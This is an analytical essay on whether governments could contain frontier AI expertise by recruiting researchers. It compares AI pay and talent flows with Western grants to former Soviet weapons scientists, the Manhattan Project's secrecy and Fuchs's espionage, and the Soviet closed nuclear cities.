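Some people will take a pay cut for work they consider important. Geoffrey Irving had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2024 to lead its research. In June 2025 the US Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels, including OpenAI's chief product officer and Meta's chief technology officer. They serve part-time and could keep their jobs, so the Army gained their advice at little loss to their companies.

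States can compel companies more easily than individual researchers. In February 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which had refused to lift certain limits on military use of its models. The act lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other business, but it does not let the government force a particular engineer to work. Engineers who object can resign unless the state also restricts where they go next. If a state did force researchers to work, supervisors could not easily tell whether a reluctant researcher had run out of ideas or was withholding them.

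### What private employers pay

| Employer or offer | Reported pay |
|---|---|
| Ordinary US federal salary, 2026 | at most $197,200 a year |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | mostly £65,000–£145,000 a year |
| China's Qiming Plan | over 700,000 yuan (about $100,000) a year, plus grants |
| Austrian fellowship, 2025 | €125,000 a year for four years |
| OpenAI, average stock award, 2025 | about $1.5 million a year |
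| Meta's package for Matt Deitke, 2025 | about $62.5 million a year for four years |

The OpenAI figure, from the Wall Street Journal, covers all employees, so the company's researchers probably earn more on average. Deitke was 24 when the New York Times reported his package, worth about $250 million in total. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Meta had offered another researcher, Andrew Tulloch, as much as $1.5 billion over six years, a description that Meta disputed. These offers are weak evidence of normal pay, but they show what a company will spend on one person when it thinks it is falling behind.

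Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026 made private employers even harder for states to match. The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press, so each 1% of the company held by staff would have been worth about $17.5 billion. Employees who leave give up any shares they have not yet fully earned, and no government can offer them an equivalent stake in a public laboratory.

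The listing could also help public employers, though, because a researcher with $20 million in shares that she can sell no longer needs a high salary. She can choose between a company and a government institute based mostly on which work she prefers.

### What 1,000 researchers would cost

The cost of matching private pay depends heavily on who the 1,000 are. Suppose most of them are worth the average OpenAI stock award plus $500,000 in salary and employment costs, ten are stars on Deitke's terms, and another 140 are senior people at $10 million each:

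| Group | Number | Cost per person per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most researchers | 850 | $2 million | $1.70 billion |
| Senior researchers | 140 | $10 million | $1.40 billion |
| Stars | 10 | $62.5 million | $0.63 billion |
| **All** | **1,000** | | **$3.73 billion** |

The senior group's size and pay are guesses. If everyone earned $2 million, payroll would be $2 billion. At the federal salary ceiling, it would be under $200 million. These figures exclude compute.

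The estimate could be too high, since most people value cash more than shares of the same nominal value, and some researchers would accept less pay to work in public service. It could also be far too low, because companies would raise their own offers to keep their best people, and the government would then have to pay each increase to the researchers it had already hired as well as to new recruits.

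The payroll would cost $3.7 billion a year, so the $5 billion committed to Genesis would cover it for about 16 months and leave nothing for chips. Still, the United States spends about $1 trillion a year on public and private research and development, so a government that considered the matter urgent could afford the payroll.

Containment could need many more than 1,000 people. A government would have to hire 96% of leading companies' technical staff to leave too few for a team of DeepSeek's size. That would cost around $18 billion a year at the same average pay. If only the 150 or so people David Luan had in mind matter, giving each of them Deitke's package would cost about $9.4 billion a year, or $37.5 billion over its four years.

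### Whether recruitment programmes get the people they want

The best evidence on a state recruitment programme comes from outside AI, in a 2023 *Science* paper by Shi, Liu and Wang, which Stanford SCCEI summarises in *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*. The paper studies Young Thousand Talents, the junior branch of China's Thousand Talents programme, which made offers to more than 3,500 scientists between 2011 and 2017. Most were under 40 and born in China. Unlike the senior branch, the junior branch required recruits to work in China full-time.

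Inside Higher Ed reported that recruits got a tax-free payment of 500,000 yuan (about $74,000) and between 1 and 3 million yuan to start a laboratory. A study of the first four cohorts, from 2011 to 2013, compared 339 scientists who had earned doctorates abroad, accepted the offer and stayed at least five years with 73 who turned it down.

Researchers who declined the offer had stronger records than those who accepted. Before the offer, they had published 2.93 papers a year, compared with 2.39 for those who accepted. They also had more research money, at about $30,000 a year against $4,400, and 89% of them already held faculty posts abroad, compared with 14% of those who accepted. Among early-career scientists in the United States with Chinese surnames, those who declined ranked on average in the top 10% and those who accepted in the top 15%.

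China's return incentive scheme mostly hired good postdocs who had no laboratory of their own. Researchers quoted in SCMP's *China's return incentive scheme lures young scientists* explained that top scientists could do independent research in either country and preferred the scientific environment in America.

Shi and colleagues then matched each returnee with a scientist who had stayed abroad, had earned a doctorate in the same field from the same institution at about the same time, and had a similar early publication record. The returnees later published 27% more papers than their peers, and 2.4 times as many as last author, the position that usually marks the head of the laboratory. After the researchers adjusted for funding and team size, the last-author figure fell to 1.4 times, and the returnees' total output was barely higher than their peers'. Axios' *China talent program increased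 young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023) notes that the gains were largest in fields that need expensive equipment, such as chemistry and the life sciences. There was no such effect in mathematics and theoretical physics.

Matching researchers on their early publications can't rule out that the returnees were already more ambitious, or that China's selectors saw promise that wasn't evident from their publications. But the results fit the simple explanation that the returnees moved to get resources and then used them.

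AI resembles chemistry here more than mathematics, because a researcher with good ideas but no chips cannot test most of them at scale. A public programme with a lot of compute should therefore appeal strongly to academics and junior researchers. It would appeal less to staff at Anthropic or OpenAI, who, like the scientists who turned China down, already have the resources. Their current jobs also pay better.

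Failing to hire the top researchers matters less for a state seeking containment than for one trying to win a race. A covert project might recruit from the same postdocs as the state, and it would not need the top tenth of the field to repeat what others had done. But there are many capable postdocs, and a state programme that makes several hundred of them laboratory heads will have them training students. After ten years, the programme may have added more people to the pool of potential recruits than it removed.

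### Researchers moving between China and the United States

For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one had made the opposite journey, according to *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a New York Times story that The Straits Times republished in October. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) concluded that Beijing's recruitment had had limited success.

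The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* covers more than 10,000 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025, about 40% of the conference's authors. It assigns researchers to the country of their first degree. It found 30 people with Chinese first degrees working in the United States for every person with an American first degree working in China, down from 46 to one in 2022. These ratios compare where researchers studied with where they work, and do not count how many moved in a given year.

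The "one" in the ratio excludes Chinese scientists who earn a doctorate in America and then go home. Most recruits to Young Thousand Talents were such returnees, so we can't use the ratio to judge whether China's return schemes work. It shows that few people educated in America from the start go to work in China, and that the imbalance has shrunk.

The same study reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures too probably reflect decisions people made over a decade or more rather than movements within the year, and some of those decisions came long before the recent visa restrictions and funding cuts. China produced 57% of the sample and employed 41%, while the United States produced 13% and employed 34%. In a sample of about 10,000, those gaps roughly match the reported loss and gain.

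China is keeping more of its AI researchers. Of the researchers with a Chinese first degree, 69% worked in China in 2025, up from 57% in 2022. The Carnegie study attributes this to jobs in China's booming AI industry and to tighter American visa rules. State grants may have helped, but private employers probably did more. None of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a degree from outside China.

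Sheehan and Zhuang tracked individual researchers, which gives a better picture of departures. They took the 100 researchers in a NeurIPS 2019 sample who had first degrees from China and were then at American institutions, and looked up where they were in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Losing 13% over six years of political tension is a good result for a government trying to retain experts.

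Retaining most experts is not enough for containment. One of the ten who left was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models. Two of the others took senior positions at large Chinese technology companies and five became professors. Yang broke no law by going home, and Moonshot works openly, but his case shows that a programme could keep nearly nine experts in ten and still lose someone who can build a team.

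### What researchers want besides money

In 2019 Remco Zwetsloot, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had papers at the leading AI conferences NeurIPS or ICML about what would affect their decision to move abroad. Professional opportunities were the most common answer, followed by lifestyle and culture, the political climate, and personal relationships. Just under half said a country's immigration policies mattered. The survey predates ChatGPT and the huge pay packages that followed it, and its questions were about choosing between countries, not between public and private employers.

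Many AI researchers do not seem to choose jobs on salary alone. Of the 87 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who stayed, 40 were professors and 41 worked for companies. Many of the professors could presumably earn more in industry, though some also have a company job.

In a *Nature* survey cited by ITIF's *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership*, more than 75% of scientists in the United States said they were considering leaving the country. The contrast with the six arrivals in Marseille suggests that recruiters should give such statements far less weight than signed contracts.

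Distrust of the government can also put researchers off applying. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt the US government had racially profiled them. An American programme would need some of these people, and its security checks could deter them.

The same difficulty applies to everyone else. The scientists Shi and colleagues studied wanted to run their own laboratories, and Wang suggested that academic freedom helped keep mathematicians and theoretical physicists in North America. Researchers who care about independence will want to choose their problems, publish their results and talk to colleagues elsewhere. A public laboratory that allowed all this would recruit well but constantly leak information. If it forbade publication and outside contact, it would have to pay even more or settle for people with fewer alternatives.

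## Did paying former Soviet weapons scientists keep their knowledge from spreading?

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, tens of thousands of people who knew how to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons were left with little or no pay. Western governments paid many of them to do civilian research. No other episode comes as close to testing whether governments can contain expertise by employing the experts. The grants seem to have kept scientists in research and made some of them less willing to work for hostile states. But much of the money went to people with no weapons experience, most of the weapons scientists did this research for only a few months a year, and some expertise reportedly reached Iran anyway.

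### The collapse of pay

State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994. Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gave this figure in a 2004 talk, which the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* summarises.

The weapons laboratories also struggled to pay their staff. The average employee at Chelyabinsk-70, one of Russia's main nuclear weapons design centres, earned about $30 a month when paid at all (Weiner, 2011, *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge*). Its director, Vladimir Nechai, killed himself in October 1996. By then, according to PONARS Eurasia, his staff had gone more than five months without pay and were "close to starvation".

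Biological weapons institutes lost people quickly. Jonathan Tucker's *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1999) reported that the institute at Obolensk lost 54% of its staff and 28% of its scientists with doctorates between 1990 and 1996. Robert Gates, then director of the CIA, told Congress in 1992 that he was particularly worried about biological weapons experts because their skills had no civilian counterpart. Western governments feared that Iran, Iraq or North Korea would hire them.

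### How the schemes chose, paid and checked people

In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. A year later the United States, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine agreed to set up a counterpart in Kyiv, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine. The two centres began funding research in 1994 and 1995. By late 1999 they had together supported about 29,000 scientists and engineers, according to *Efforts to Strengthen Export Controls and Combat Illicit Trafficking and Brain Drain* (Parrish and Robinson, 2000).

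GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how projects with American funding worked:

1. A team of scientists proposed a piece of civilian research. Their own government had to approve it and certify which of them were senior weapons scientists.
2. The US Departments of State, Defense and Energy looked for conflicts with American policy and for military uses. They turned down a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads.
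3. American scientists judged whether the research was any good. Officials recommended rejecting a project if senior weapons scientists made up less than half of the team.
4. The centre checked the team's quarterly accounts and then paid each scientist's personal bank account, so the money did not pass through the institute.
5. The centre's staff visited at least once during the project, interviewed scientists in confidence and compared their timesheets with the accounts. Pentagon auditors checked a sample of projects as well.

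Senior scientists earned $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, which was about five times the average wage in Russia and ten times the average in Ukraine.

The auditors looked at 35 projects and found that the centres were following their procedures. The most serious violation that officials in Kyiv could recall was a scientist who had charged for time he spent in hospital. But nobody monitored what scientists did when they were not working on a project, which was most of the year for most of them. Of the 6,544 senior scientists on American-funded projects in 2000, nearly half spent 50 days or fewer on them and only 207 spent 200 days or more. The contracts also let them continue their institutes' other research, including work on Russian nuclear weapons. Washington could tolerate this because Russia already had the weapons and the aim was to keep the knowledge from spreading elsewhere.

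The State Department could pay only scientists whose government put them forward. Four biological institutes under the Russian Ministry of Defence never submitted a proposal. No one knew how many weapons scientists there were, either. Estimates of the number of senior ones when the Soviet Union collapsed ranged from 30,000 to 75,000. American projects had employed 9,700 of them by the end of 2000, which was between an eighth and a third of the total.

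In 1994 the US Department of Energy started a separate scheme, the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention. It supplemented scientists' pay in the short term and tried to find them permanent private-sector jobs in the long term. An American national laboratory oversaw each project, and in later projects an American company shared the cost. Participants declared their own weapons experience when they applied for payment, and their institute's director and a government ministry certified it. The department wanted at least 60% of the people on each project to have relevant experience from before 1991.

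The scheme's payments often arrived late. At nine of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes that GAO's staff contacted for a later audit, scientists reported waiting three months to a year for payment. Such delays risked exposing scientists to the financial temptation the scheme was meant to protect them from.

### What scientists said they would do

*Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) used a survey of the scientists to find out whether such schemes worked. A Russian polling firm interviewed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 institutes between November 2002 and January 2003. Half had received Western grants, 12% had applied without success and 38% had never applied.

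Of the respondents, 21% said they would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work. The figure was 12% among those who had received a Western grant and 25% among everyone else. Russian grants made no such difference, according to the abstract of a 2005 conference paper on the survey, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*. Older scientists, women and people who lived in or near Moscow were less willing to go. Scientists who had done weapons-related research were as willing as the rest.

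Winners of Russian grants were no less willing to go, which is some evidence that the effect of Western grants wasn't just a result of more successful scientists winning them and having less reason to leave. This doesn't settle the matter, because Russian grants were usually small. Nobody assigned the grants at random, and scientists who already felt at home with Western colleagues may have been more likely to seek Western money and less likely to consider going to North Korea. Rejected applicants would make a better comparison group, since they had sought Western money too, but the 25% figure combines them with people who never applied.

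The survey has other weaknesses, several of which Gerber and Ball (2008) describe in *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*:

- **Who took part.** The atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes. The survey covered only "open" institutes, which did civilian as well as military research, and only those where someone had received money from the Moscow centre. The abstract of the 2005 article calls the respondents weapons scientists, but many had probably never worked on a weapon.
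- **Who was missing.** The polling firm had to replace 130 of the scientists it first selected because they were working abroad or far away, and another 83 because they no longer worked at the institute. A survey about willingness to leave therefore missed many people who had already left.
- **Who paid.** The State Department, which oversaw American participation in the Moscow centre, funded the survey. The centre supplied lists of applicants and letters of introduction. Gerber and Ball say officials never pressed them to shape the results.
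- **What respondents knew.** Interviewers told them that the study would evaluate Western support for Russian science. A grant holder who hoped for another grant had an obvious reason to say that he would never work in Iran.

The questions were also about intentions. Scientists who said they "would consider" going may have been ready to leave or only mildly curious about the salary, and far fewer than a fifth of Russia's scientists are known to have gone. The difference between 12% and 25% is a better guide than either figure alone, provided that grant holders and others exaggerated or concealed their willingness to the same degree. The interviewers' introduction is a reason to doubt that they did.

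In 2004 Gerber and Ball got into 11 closed biological institutes and collected 600 more interviews. But the institutes insisted that their own employees ask the questions, so respondents were probably talking to colleagues. Gerber and Ball left these interviews out of their 2008 analysis.

### What the Soros grants changed

Stronger evidence about cause and effect comes from *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017), a study of a private scheme that paid over 28,000 scientists. In December 1992 the financier George Soros announced $100 million for former Soviet scientists, and the following year his foundation began giving emergency grants of $500, then roughly a year's salary. To qualify, scientists had to have published at least three papers in recognised journals since 1988. They also had to certify that they had earned no more than $1,000 in 1992 and meant to spend most of 1993 on research.

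The three-paper rule created something close to an experiment. A physicist who published two papers in 1992 and one in 1988 qualified for a grant, but a physicist with the same record except that the earlier paper came out in 1987 did not. Two such physicists are likely to be equally able and keen to stay in science, so any later difference between the groups probably comes from the grant. Nobody could cheat by changing the date of an old paper, because it had appeared years before Soros announced the grants.

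Many people who qualified did not apply, which complicates the calculation. Ganguli (2011), in the working-paper version of *Saving Soviet Science*, found that scientists just above the cut-off were only about 15 percentage points more likely to get a grant than those just below it. They published about 0.4 more papers each between 1994 and 1997. If the grant caused the whole difference, and only 15 in 100 people got a grant because of the cut-off, the effect on each of those 15 must have been much larger:

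effect per recipient = 0.4 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.7 papers

The estimate from a fuller statistical model was 1.9 extra papers, while scientists just below the cut-off published an average of 1.7. As a check, Ganguli repeated the comparison at an imaginary cut-off that did not affect who got a grant, and the difference in later publications disappeared.

The working paper also estimates that a $500 grant raised a scientist's chance of still being in science between 1998 and 2002 by 40 percentage points, from about 50%. The 2017 article also concludes that the grants kept scientists in science, with long-lasting effects. Strictly, these estimates apply only to scientists near the cut-off, who were less productive than most recipients.

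But Ganguli measured whether scientists kept publishing, not whether they refused weapons work. The recipients were basic researchers, and nobody checked what they did with the money. A chemist who kept publishing while advising Iran on weapons would count as a success. The measure would also treat a chemist who left the field to run a shop as a failure, although this would contain his knowledge as well as keeping him in civilian research, and perhaps better, because his knowledge would go out of date.

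The $500 grants seem to have reduced emigration among scientists in Moscow but had no significant effect overall. A second grant of $1,000, for the research teams of leading scientists, apparently made it easier for the team leaders to emigrate. Ganguli suggests the grant kept them productive enough to get jobs abroad later. Supporting an expert's career makes them more attractive to other employers, and a public AI programme would have the same problem.

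### Who got the money

The Energy Department said that by April 2007 it had supplemented the pay of more than 16,770 people through the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) checked the payment records of 97 projects with 6,453 participants. More than half (54%) claimed no weapons experience. These people received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid to individuals, and 58 of the 97 projects missed the department's 60% target. About 15% of participants were born in 1970 or later, making them too young to have contributed much to Soviet weapons.

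The department had up to ten stages of review but still could not reliably establish who the participants were. The Russian government would not supply their résumés, and lists of participants changed after officials had approved them. One project to find new bioactive compounds began with 27 names and ended up paying 152 people. In another project, an official at an American laboratory was confident that an institute had worked on biological weapons, until its project leader told the auditors that it never had. The department cancelled that project the same month.

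Private jobs were even harder to count. The department reported that it had helped create 2,790, of which 898 were part-time. It accepted these figures from companies and institutes without checking them. It attributed 510 jobs to one nuclear fuel project, but more than 400 of those depended on another contract from the same department. When the auditors asked, no more than 12 people were still doing related work.

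The Energy Department replied that it did not need to reassess the programme and that an internal review had already justified it. Experts at its laboratories had told the auditors that American agencies put little weight on what scientists say when asked directly about weapons work. This objection is fair, since three laboratory officials believed that Russian law forbade such questions, and a scientist with a secret past might well have ticked the box for no experience. The true share of participants without weapons experience could therefore be lower than 54%. But the department had no better evidence, and the auditors found no written analysis of participants' weapons backgrounds in the project files they reviewed.

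The department nevertheless changed its practice. GAO noted in a follow-up that the department's intelligence office had begun to check lists of participants. The department also reviewed every payment since 1994, cancelled two projects at an institute of possible concern and decided to phase out more than 50 projects at institutes it considered lower priorities.

The auditors may have been too hard on the payments to younger scientists. Officials at Lawrence Livermore argued that older colleagues could pass weapons expertise on to them, and Ball and Gerber's survey suggests that younger scientists were more willing to go abroad. A young scientist who knew little but was willing to leave could be a bigger risk than a retired bomb designer with family in Moscow. The risk would have had to be judged case by case, and the department did not know enough to do that.

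Weiner studied four American programmes, run by the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, that aimed to contain former Soviet weapons expertise. She puts total spending on this work at more than $1.2 billion by 2008. She argues that the programmes would have disappointed even without the small budgets, weak coordination or Russian obstruction that many experts blamed, because each department defined the task and measured success in ways that served its own interests. She also credits the programmes with providing some weapons scientists with their only or main income in the worst years.

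The audit supports her on at least one point, because a senior Energy Department official told GAO that the department had expanded the programme into new areas to keep it relevant. Agencies also find it much easier to count the people they have paid than to identify those who would otherwise have worked for Iran. A public AI programme that had to justify its budget by its headcount would face the same pressure to hire whoever was easiest to recruit.

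### Expertise that spread anyway

Most of the known cases involve Iran. Issues in Science and Technology cites a New York Times report from December 1998 that Iran had offered former biological weapons scientists as much as $5,000 a month. The Moscow centre's research grants were worth about $400 to $700 a month. Most of the scientists turned Iran down, but Russian colleagues said at least five had gone there.

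Many people refused an offer at least seven times as large as a Western grant. Tucker's explanation is that few Russians wanted to leave their family and friends and live in an alien culture, even for more money. If he is right, the schemes only had to pay enough for people to stay at home, because most already wanted to.

Scientists could pass on knowledge without emigrating. The Moscow newspaper Kommersant reported that in 1998 the director of a Russian plant-disease institute led a delegation to Tehran and told his hosts how to use plant pathogens to destroy crops. Tucker also thought that scientists might be "moonlighting by modem", or advising foreign weapons programmes by e-mail or fax while keeping their ordinary jobs. He gave no confirmed case, and such work would have been very hard to detect.

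Knowledge could spread through institutions that taught foreigners. In July 1998 the Russian government, citing national security, closed a training course for Iranian students at the Baltic State Technical University in St Petersburg. Parrish and Robinson called this "brain drain through training" and thought the risk of more cases remained high. Paying a professor to do civilian research does little to contain his knowledge if his university can charge foreigners to attend his lectures. Part-time grants also left scientists plenty of time to teach.

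Nobody has a full count of the weapons scientists who left the former Soviet Union. About 300 had left by 1999 from Biopreparat, the ostensibly civilian side of the Soviet biological weapons programme. A Pentagon adviser knew that they had gone to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, but not how many had gone to countries that might want biological weapons. Some scientists who tried to sell their expertise found no buyer. Igor Domaradskij, a former director at Obolensk, wrote in his memoirs that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in 1992 and heard nothing back.

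A committee of the US National Academies considered the Moscow centre a success at modest cost, but warned that it could not prevent determined espionage. One or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave American atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, could do serious damage. The centre could reduce the number of desperate scientists, but it had much less to offer those with other motives.

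The feared mass exodus never happened. The schemes may have helped, but some scientists would have stayed anyway because they were attached to home, and the Russian economy grew by about 6% a year from 1998 to 2006. By 2007, officials at 14 of the 22 institutes the auditors contacted said they were paying salaries regularly and saw little danger of staff moving to countries of concern. Many worried more about losing people to the United States and Western Europe.

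### Iraq, Libya and the end of the Moscow centre

From 2004 the Energy Department applied the same approach to scientists in Iraq and Libya, at the State Department's request. By May 2007 it had spent about $2.7 million in Iraq and approved 29 projects, on subjects such as radon exposure and salt-tolerant wheat. Officials kept the projects short because of the violence, and most had no commercial prospects. Paying for research could not protect scientists from the violence, which was one of their strongest reasons to leave.

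The department thought about 200 scientists in Libya had dangerous knowledge. The Libyan government said it would keep paying them, so the Americans concentrated on converting facilities. One project helped scientists at Libya's former nuclear research centre move into desalination. By May 2007 the department had spent $934,000 on Libya, but only about $24,000 of that was spent in the country. The rest went to American laboratories for management and oversight, so American wages were not what kept Libya's experts at home.

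Russia eventually stopped wanting the help. A deputy head of its atomic energy agency said in 2006 that Russia found it easier to pay for its own nuclear security, and a senior colleague told GAO the next year that Russian scientists no longer posed a risk. By the end of 2007 the Moscow centre had funded 2,578 projects with 69,218 participants, according to figures cited by Gerber and Ball. Foreign governments had paid for most of this work, but they could do so only while Russia agreed. In August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal from the centre, which moved to Kazakhstan about five years later. A joint AI programme that employed Chinese or American researchers in their own countries would likewise depend on the consent of those governments.

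### How far this carries over to AI

The biggest difference is money. Soros's $500 grants cost about $14 million in total, less than a quarter of the yearly value of Meta's reported package for Matt Deitke. The $1.2 billion the United States spent up to 2008 would pay 1,000 AI researchers at private rates for about four months. The schemes for Soviet scientists were cheap because the scientists' other prospects were bad. An unemployed bomb designer might choose between a Western grant, a job outside science and an offer from Iran, while an OpenAI researcher who turns down a public programme still has a lawful and very well-paid job.

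The Soros grants provide some evidence that payments may matter less to people with better prospects. The grants had a large effect on whether scientists outside Moscow stayed in science. In Moscow, where wages were higher and other jobs and funding were easier to find, Ganguli detected no such effect. AI researchers in December 2026 have far better alternatives than scientists in Moscow had in 1993.

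An international halt to frontier AI could very quickly make a redirection programme more attractive than it is now. Thousands of people would lose the work they were trained for, as in 1991, and many would also lose much of their wealth, because they hold it in shares of the companies that the halt would hit. The comparison with Russia would still be imperfect, since good programmers could find other jobs in software and many would have savings. Those who turned to unauthorised work would more often do so out of conviction or ambition than because they could not feed their children.

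AI researchers may also have less need to move. Working for Iran usually meant going to Tehran, which put off most of the scientists who received offers. A machine-learning engineer can write code for a foreign project from home, as long as someone else supplies the chips. Tucker feared this kind of remote work by modem in 1999, and it is now common. Three-quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects in 2000 worked on them for 100 days or fewer. A public AI programme on those terms would leave an engineer at least 265 days a year for other clients. It would have to employ her full-time, and even then its managers would know little about any work she did in the evenings.

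Leading AI researchers would be easier to identify than Soviet weapons scientists were. The Soviet Union kept those scientists' careers secret, and Western officials never found out how many there were. Many leading AI researchers have published papers under their own names, and several companies list the contributors to their models. Within a few weeks, a government could draw up a reasonable first list of people to approach, although it would miss recent recruits and the staff of companies that publish little.

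## Did secret state programmes keep a field's knowledge inside?

Several states have employed most of the people who understood a dangerous technology and sworn them to secrecy. Their programmes kept technical details from the public for years, sometimes for decades. They were much less successful at keeping secrets from determined rivals, who needed only one or two well-placed informants. In cryptography, outsiders independently worked out some of the most important secrets. AI looks more like cryptography than like nuclear weapons, except that AI developers need large numbers of chips.

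### The Manhattan Project

Some physicists tried to keep nuclear secrets before any government asked them to. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, urged colleagues to stop publishing on chain reactions, in which each atom that splits causes others to split. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes one group's concerted attempt to restrict this knowledge, which failed within weeks because Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published anyway. American journals began holding back fission papers only in 1940.

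That later silence may have done some good. In 1940 Szilard and Enrico Fermi withheld measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists got a worse result with their own graphite and chose heavy water, which was very scarce. Historians disagree about how much publication would have helped the Germans, some of whom suspected that impurities had spoiled their graphite measurement.

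The US Army took over atomic bomb research in 1942. Its Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, most of them building or running factories. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the design laboratory at Los Alamos, recruited physicists personally and sometimes took whole teams, as when a uranium project at Princeton shut down and much of its staff moved to Los Alamos. Recruits earned roughly what they had before. Many came because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and because the people they most wanted to work with were going too.

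General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each person to know only what the job required. He put uranium enrichment in Tennessee, plutonium production in Washington State and bomb design in New Mexico. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women watched dials and turned knobs on enrichment machines without knowing what the machines were for.

Restricting what workers knew had drawbacks. Richard Feynman later recalled that workers at Oak Ridge had been storing uranium solution in dangerous quantities because nobody had told them it could start a chain reaction, and he had to go there to explain. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer insisted that scientists discuss the whole problem, and he held a weekly colloquium that Groves disliked. Open discussion probably made the work faster, but it also meant that each scientist knew more that could be leaked.

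Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, joined the British atomic bomb project in 1941 and began passing its results to Soviet intelligence the same year. British security cleared him despite a German consul's report about his politics, and the Americans relied on that clearance when he arrived with a British team in 1943. At Los Alamos he worked on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it detonates. In June 1945, six weeks before the first test, he gave a courier in Santa Fe a description of the bomb with its main dimensions. He had already turned down the courier's offer of money, so a higher salary is unlikely to have stopped him.

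Theodore Hall, a younger physicist at Los Alamos, independently gave Moscow another account, which Soviet scientists could check against Fuchs's. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved it a year or two. The Soviet Union had spent much of the four years since Fuchs's meeting in Santa Fe finding uranium and building reactors, which it had to do even with the plans. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, more than eight years after he started spying.

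Some knowledge left secret programmes lawfully. William Penney had already gone home to Britain from Los Alamos when Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation with the country in 1946. He led the team that built the British bomb, which was tested in 1952. Members of a joint AI laboratory could likewise use what they had learned there to build their own systems after a political quarrel.

The American government itself also released part of the secret. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project's physics and production methods. The papers announcing the discovery of plutonium, which their authors had held back since 1941, followed in 1946. APS News (2024) reprints letters about the decision. Edward Condon, then president of the American Physical Society, agreed that more delay would only harm research, but he wanted to check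 every possible way before going ahead because of the "spy scare hysteria" of the time.

### What Flerov read into the silence

Withholding papers could also reveal that a secret programme existed. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, and nobody in America responded. Two years later Flerov, by then a Red Army lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had vanished from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union build its own.

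The bookseller Ptak quotes a similar recollection by Igor Golovin, who worked with the Soviet project's leader, Igor Kurchatov. Golovin said the lack of an American response to the 1940 discovery helped convince the Soviets.

Flerov was right, but his letter was probably not decisive. Soviet intelligence had obtained a British report on the feasibility of a bomb in the autumn of 1941. Even earlier, in February, Maslov (1941) had urged military use of atomic energy in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, based on recent research, most of it published abroad. American journals had already printed enough to interest a competent physicist before they stopped publishing such research. Flerov returned from the front in 1943, after spies had confirmed the Western project, and according to the Nuclear Museum he was present at the 1949 test.

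A large state AI programme would be much easier to notice than the American atomic bomb programme, which the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov inferred in 1942 from the lack of new fission papers. If a thousand well-known AI researchers changed employer within a few months and stopped publishing, foreign governments could easily work out why. The lack of papers alone would be weaker evidence than it was in 1942, though, because the leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret.

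### The Soviet closed cities

The Soviet Union went further than Groves and built whole towns for weapons work. From 1946 it left them off public maps and fenced and guarded them. By the end of the Soviet period, about 700,000 people lived in ten of these nuclear cities. Staff at one of them, Chelyabinsk-70, went unpaid for months in 1996.

Residents had better-stocked shops, newer flats, better schools and higher pay than most Soviet citizens. In exchange, they could not tell outsiders where they lived or what they did, and relatives needed a permit to visit. People who knew secrets had almost no chance of travelling abroad. In the early years, some residents could not leave town even for a holiday.

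Secrecy in the Soviet Union's closed nuclear cities kept bomb designs from leaking for more than 40 years. Historians know of no weapons designer from these cities who defected or sold a design to a foreign power before 1991, though intelligence services may still be hiding such cases. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb at Arzamas-16, kept the technical secrets even after he lost his clearance in 1968 over an essay published abroad and became the country's best-known dissident. When he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975, the government refused to let him collect it because of what he knew.

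The Soviet nuclear cities were harder to hide than the bomb designs, and American spy planes photographed several of them in the late 1950s. The Soviet government also shared some knowledge deliberately. In 1958 it sent specialists to Beijing to explain how an atomic bomb worked. China tested its own in 1964, after the two countries had fallen out.

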